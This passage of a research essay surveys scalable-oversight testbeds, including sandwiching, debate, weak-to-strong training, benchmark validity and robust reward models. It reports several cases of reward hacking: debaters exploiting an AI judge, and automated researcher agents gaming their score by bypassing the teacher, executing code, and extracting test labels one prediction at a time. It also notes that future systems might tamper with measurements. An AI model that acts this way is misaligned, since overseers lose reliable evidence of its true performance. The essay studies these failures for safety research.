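*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is an exception, although its judge is an AI. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human judgements with a model's. During training, one player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies and the judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also cite an experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Repeating such experiments with people would be expensive,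 because reinforcement learning needs many judgements.

### Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's objections

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a draft of Cotra's proposal treated the model as a black box. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He was more hopeful about finding the knowledge inside the model than about giving the model better feedback from outside. Cotra was also interested in this approach and added it to her post, but she doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would be enough when a model uses concepts that people don't have. The difficulty of telling a feature for "true" from one for "believed by smart people" supports her doubt.

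Yudkowsky thought sandwiching was a separate project, and in some ways a more ambitious one. But he saw a worthwhile experiment in it, where researchers look for a method that stops a model from fooling people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. He warned against trying too many times or using too capable a system. After enough attempts, researchers might find a method whose failures the people checking also miss. Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work, and that she liked sandwiching because the problem was concrete and progress was easy to recognize.

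Hubinger expected that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, most of which would teach researchers little about alignment. He preferred to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a way to check that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. If they instead set out to "make GPT-3 honest", they might spend their time correcting errors that anyone could notice. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, but he still worried about useless product engineering.

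The experiments so far have mostly avoided the waste that Hubinger feared, because none of them tried to build a useful product. But they did so by using questions with a few fixed answers, which are very different from the open-ended advice and stories that Cotra had in mind. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work.

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen once models knew more than the experts. Cotra expected that a method that had worked in several subjects and for people of varying skill would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best experts. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions that had held in their experiments but might not hold later. For example, the model may have been unable to understand human psychology in detail, or the researchers may have optimized it only lightly.

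### When models match the experts

Models now match or beat experts on many tasks, so it is getting harder to find experts who can serve as the upper layer of the sandwich. One option is to choose tasks where expert judgement is still useful. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements. They can't fully describe what they want or reliably check the result, so experts judge how closely the document matches what the non-experts intended. This is close to Cotra's original design. It may also stay usable for longer than most versions, because a model can program better than any expert and still misunderstand what its user wants.

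Researchers can also limit the overseer's information instead of their skill. The five-minute limit on QuALITY did this, as did the debates about a text that the judge couldn't read. Someone who has read the whole text can supply the correct answer, however capable the model is. But a person who lacks only information can often answer the question after seeing a single quotation, while a person who can't follow a proof may be no better off after reading all of it.

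Cotra suggested that in some cases researchers could check a model's supervision by waiting to see what happened. They could train one stock-picking model on analysts' judgements and another on what prices did over the following year. If the model trained on judgements did as well as the one trained on prices, the analysts' supervision had probably brought out most of what the model could do. She thought this was reasonable for research but risky to rely on later, when AI systems might be able to tamper with the measurements.

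Experts who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses this for questions that cross several specialities. For example, a heart specialist might not know the right diagnosis but could say that one option is definitely wrong. Suppose there are four options and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly would then pick that option about a third of the time. If the model picks ruled-out options on 5% of questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%.

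In tests on benchmarks with known answers, this approach measured a model's performance without using those answers. In practice, though, specialists would probably rule out the most obviously wrong options. A good model would avoid those too, so the method would overestimate its accuracy. It would also miss any error the specialists shared with the model.

Research is harder still, because there may be no agreed answer to compare with. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) asked three people to compare research proposals written by different AI models. The raters spotted deliberately naive proposals in 11 of 12 judgements. But when they chose the better of two serious proposals, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore used the majority's choices only as a rough check, not as the correct answers.

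Breaking the work into smaller questions doesn't necessarily help. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most proposed oversight methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Their example is deciding how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the next AI system is scheming against its developers. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and a mistake could undermine every safety argument that relies on the experiment. A sandwiching study of such work could show whether non-experts reach the same verdict as experts, but not whether that verdict is right.

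## Whether results on a testbed carry over

A testbed's resemblance to real oversight is a reason to expect its results to carry over, but it doesn't show that they do. To find out, researchers have to use those results to predict what will happen elsewhere, then check the predictions.

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict some other result they care about. A written driving test might be a good measure of whether people know the rules of the road. Accident records could show whether it also predicts who will crash.

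*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI researchers often claim far more than their benchmarks test. Its main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers came to treat both as measures of general abilities such as "language understanding", although their makers had largely chosen tasks for convenience. The paper cites an earlier complaint that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

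Waterbirds is a fair test of whether a network can ignore the background when it classifies birds. Treating its score as a measure of robustness to spurious cues in general is a broader claim, and it is already doubtful because results conflict across image benchmarks. Treating the score as evidence about oversight is an even broader claim.

### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an unusually direct test of whether methods carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the test, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training, using a small Qwen model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The student judged which of two chat answers was better. The score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 is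 the student's ceiling.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by test score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

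Tests on tasks the agents hadn't worked on provide better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking answers in mathematics and code, changing only settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgement the student had before training, which was much weaker on code.

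The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat answers were more helpful. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it was a different method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. So we don't know how the method that scored 0.97 would have done on Sonnet 4.

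The failed method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from which answer the untrained student favors. On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea and a simple scoring method, in which the model had to choose A or B immediately. Letting the model reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

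The failures on code and on Sonnet 4 seem to have a similar cause, since both methods needed a student whose untrained judgement was already good. A developer could check for that before using either method on a new task, and the check might well be a better guide than the method's score on chat data. These tasks were also fairly similar, since in all of them a language model chose between answers or checked them, whereas classifying bird photographs and judging an assistant's advice are much less alike.

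The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

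Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on the out-of-distribution questions, presumably because the same patterns held there. The second test set therefore didn't reliably expose these methods. Image benchmarks have the same weakness when the spurious cue still works on the test data.

### Benchmark scores and behaviour in audits

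A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more success. In it, agents developed training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved on all of them. For all ten problems, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

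Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. In one experiment, the agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. These results are a good reason to be wary of a method developed on Waterbirds alone.

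Chen and colleagues also tested how well benchmark scores predicted behaviour in an audit. In the audit, one AI model generates situations that might provoke the problem, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For two of the problems, they audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the benchmark ranking.

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
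|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks were good at separating poor methods from decent ones, but methods at the top of the ranking did little or no better in the audit than those in the middle. With only four methods per problem, we can't tell whether the benefit of a higher rank stops at the middle or keeps growing slowly. If Waterbirds behaved similarly, it would be reasonable to discard a method that did badly on it, but a two-point lead near the top would be little reason to prefer one method over another.

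Benchmark rankings could also be wrong. In another experiment, agents could only train methods that an AI judge considered novel. For sycophancy, the best novel method beat the best method found without this restriction on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than no training. For power seeking, the two methods scored about the same on the benchmarks, but the novel one was much safer in the audit.

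The audit is itself a stand-in for behaviour in real use. In a test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers dropped the public benchmarks and had agents optimize audit scores directly. The best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is much better than the result on Sonnet 4, but here the agents worked directly on the target model and didn't have to transfer a method from a smaller one.

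### Robustness methods on reward models

Few researchers have taken a method that did well on group-robustness data and tested it on reward models or human oversight. Researchers more often borrow the general idea and design a new method.

The failure seems to carry over to reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes reward models trained on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers. On test data where that link was weaker, an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, slightly below the 49% from random scores. With a different planted cue, it was 31%.

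The closest thing to a direct test of one method on both kinds of data is HyRe, which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) propose in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Two of them had also worked on DivDis, and HyRe similarly trains a network with many output heads and uses a few labelled examples to choose between them. Instead of keeping one head, it gives each a weight:

weight of head k ∝ exp(−number of mistakes head k makes on the labelled examples)

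A head that makes three fewer mistakes than another gets about 20 times as much weight. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, HyRe raised a small reward model's accuracy from 88.4% to 89.7% and a larger one's from 94.0% to 95.0%, using ten labelled examples for each type of comparison. With one example instead of ten, the small model did worse than it had without HyRe.

On four datasets from the WILDS robustness benchmarks, HyRe did no better than averaging the heads equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that HyRe helps when people's preferences differ, but that the shifts in WILDS are of a different kind, and possibly none of the heads learned the right rule for them. Anyone who had tried HyRe only on those datasets would have abandoned a method that helps reward models. Like DivDis, HyRe needs an overseer who labels those few examples correctly.

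*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) borrows from work on shortcuts in image classifiers. Its method, PRISM, penalizes a reward model when its scores follow features such as length or sycophancy, which GPT-4o rates for each answer. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 87.0% for the best rival method. The paper gives 83.6% for ordinary training, but the four category scores it lists for that model average 84.7%, so the gain over ordinary training is probably nearer 3 points than 4.

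PRISM also had the best average on RM-Bench, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the next model. But it scored 90.6% on the Easy pairs and only 46.9% on the Hard pairs, where the correct answer has the plainer style. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The 44-point gap between Easy and Hard pairs suggests that the model still relied heavily on style, so the low correlations are weak evidence that PRISM solved the problem.

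*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a clearer success on a much simpler task. Each question listed five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model had to pick the odd one out. When every training question contained four fruits, the rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" also fitted every label. An ordinary reward model often did no better than guessing on a new category, while a method that also used unlabelled questions from that category learned the intended rule. The task is much like HappyFaces and similarly far from a real preference dataset.

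The worst-group objective has also moved to preference data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies it to groups of people with different preferences. Because concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance, the paper also proposes a compromise:

loss = (1 − χ) × average loss over groups + χ × loss of the worst group

Setting χ to 0 gives the average and setting it to 1 gives the worst group alone. If the worst group is hard to fit because its labels are wrong, a higher χ makes the model fit those errors more closely.

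*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses group robustness during reinforcement learning. The method repeatedly sorts the model's answers into two groups with very different rewards, then penalizes the difference. Unlike in Waterbirds, the groups can change as the model does. The paper reports better results than standard reinforcement learning for a general assistant and for summarizing text. But the rewards still come from a reward model, so evening them out between groups doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

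Optimization can also defeat a fix that should work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected exploits from a training run and used them to make about 15,000 new comparisons, which it added to the original 30,000, much like adding conflict cases to Waterbirds. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on the test set. When an assistant was optimized against it, the assistant's results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, as had happened with the old model, and most of the exploits were new.

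### Tasks with no answer to check

These studies could check whether a method had carried over because they had some way to score the second task. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that nobody can score reliably. They argue that training on human approval isn't enough for research questions that people judge badly, because approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Developers might instead train an AI on an easier task and rely on it to generalize.

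For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing a new test that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not help. They also can't measure how much of the skill carried over, because that would require judging the new test, which is what they needed help with.

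Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it or find better ways to evaluate the hard task, perhaps through scalable oversight. In most sciences, people can also learn from failed attempts, but an AI developer might discover this kind of mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

They also warn against counting studies that share an assumption as independent evidence. For example, if a method succeeds on ten image benchmarks whose labels are all correct, those results are no evidence about what happens when labels are wrong.

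Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by working only on failures that benchmarks can measure. Anthropic, however, hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to judge vaguer questions. That would depend on the kind of generalization that Bowkis and colleagues distrust, and the drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code gives some support to their doubts.

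This shows only that developers might not be able to tell whether generalization will fail, not that it will. The paper suggests testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended. The answers would be available for scoring, but the systems couldn't have memorized them. A good record of predictions on such problems would be much stronger evidence than resemblance, although it would cover only problems that people had solved.

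### The case for simple testbeds

Simple testbeds let researchers try many things quickly. Raji and colleagues, despite their criticisms, describe how shared tasks changed research on speech recognition and translation from the 1980s. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many to test with sandwiching experiments, and each was trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

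Researchers can also change one thing at a time. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) relabelled a set of summaries with a single reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and built training sets that varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of comparisons. In ordinary preference data, length varies along with many other things, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. Liu, Dong and Lei needed similar control to find that balancing the student's data can do harm when the teacher is biased.

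Even when an experiment changes only one thing, the effect can differ between tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training data with a planted cue at rates of 10% and 90%. With one common training method, raising the rate lowered accuracy on an instruction-following task from 40.1% to 37.1% but increased it on a second task from 11.9% to 13.3%.

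Even a testbed with modest predictive validity can save a lot of work. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate methods would help with real oversight, and that a testbed passes 80% of the useful methods and 20% of the others. It would pass 4 useful methods and 19 useless ones. Researchers could then run expensive experiments on 23 methods instead of 100, and about 17% of those would be useful instead of 5%. But if the testbed passed 20% of both kinds, it would reject four of the five useful methods and leave the proportion at 5%.

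Nobody seems to have estimated these rates for Waterbirds. Estimating them would require testing the methods that passed on Waterbirds, and some that failed, on a harder problem with known answers. This would take more work than testing only the methods that passed, but researchers might find a useful method like HyRe, which they would have rejected if they had screened it on WILDS.
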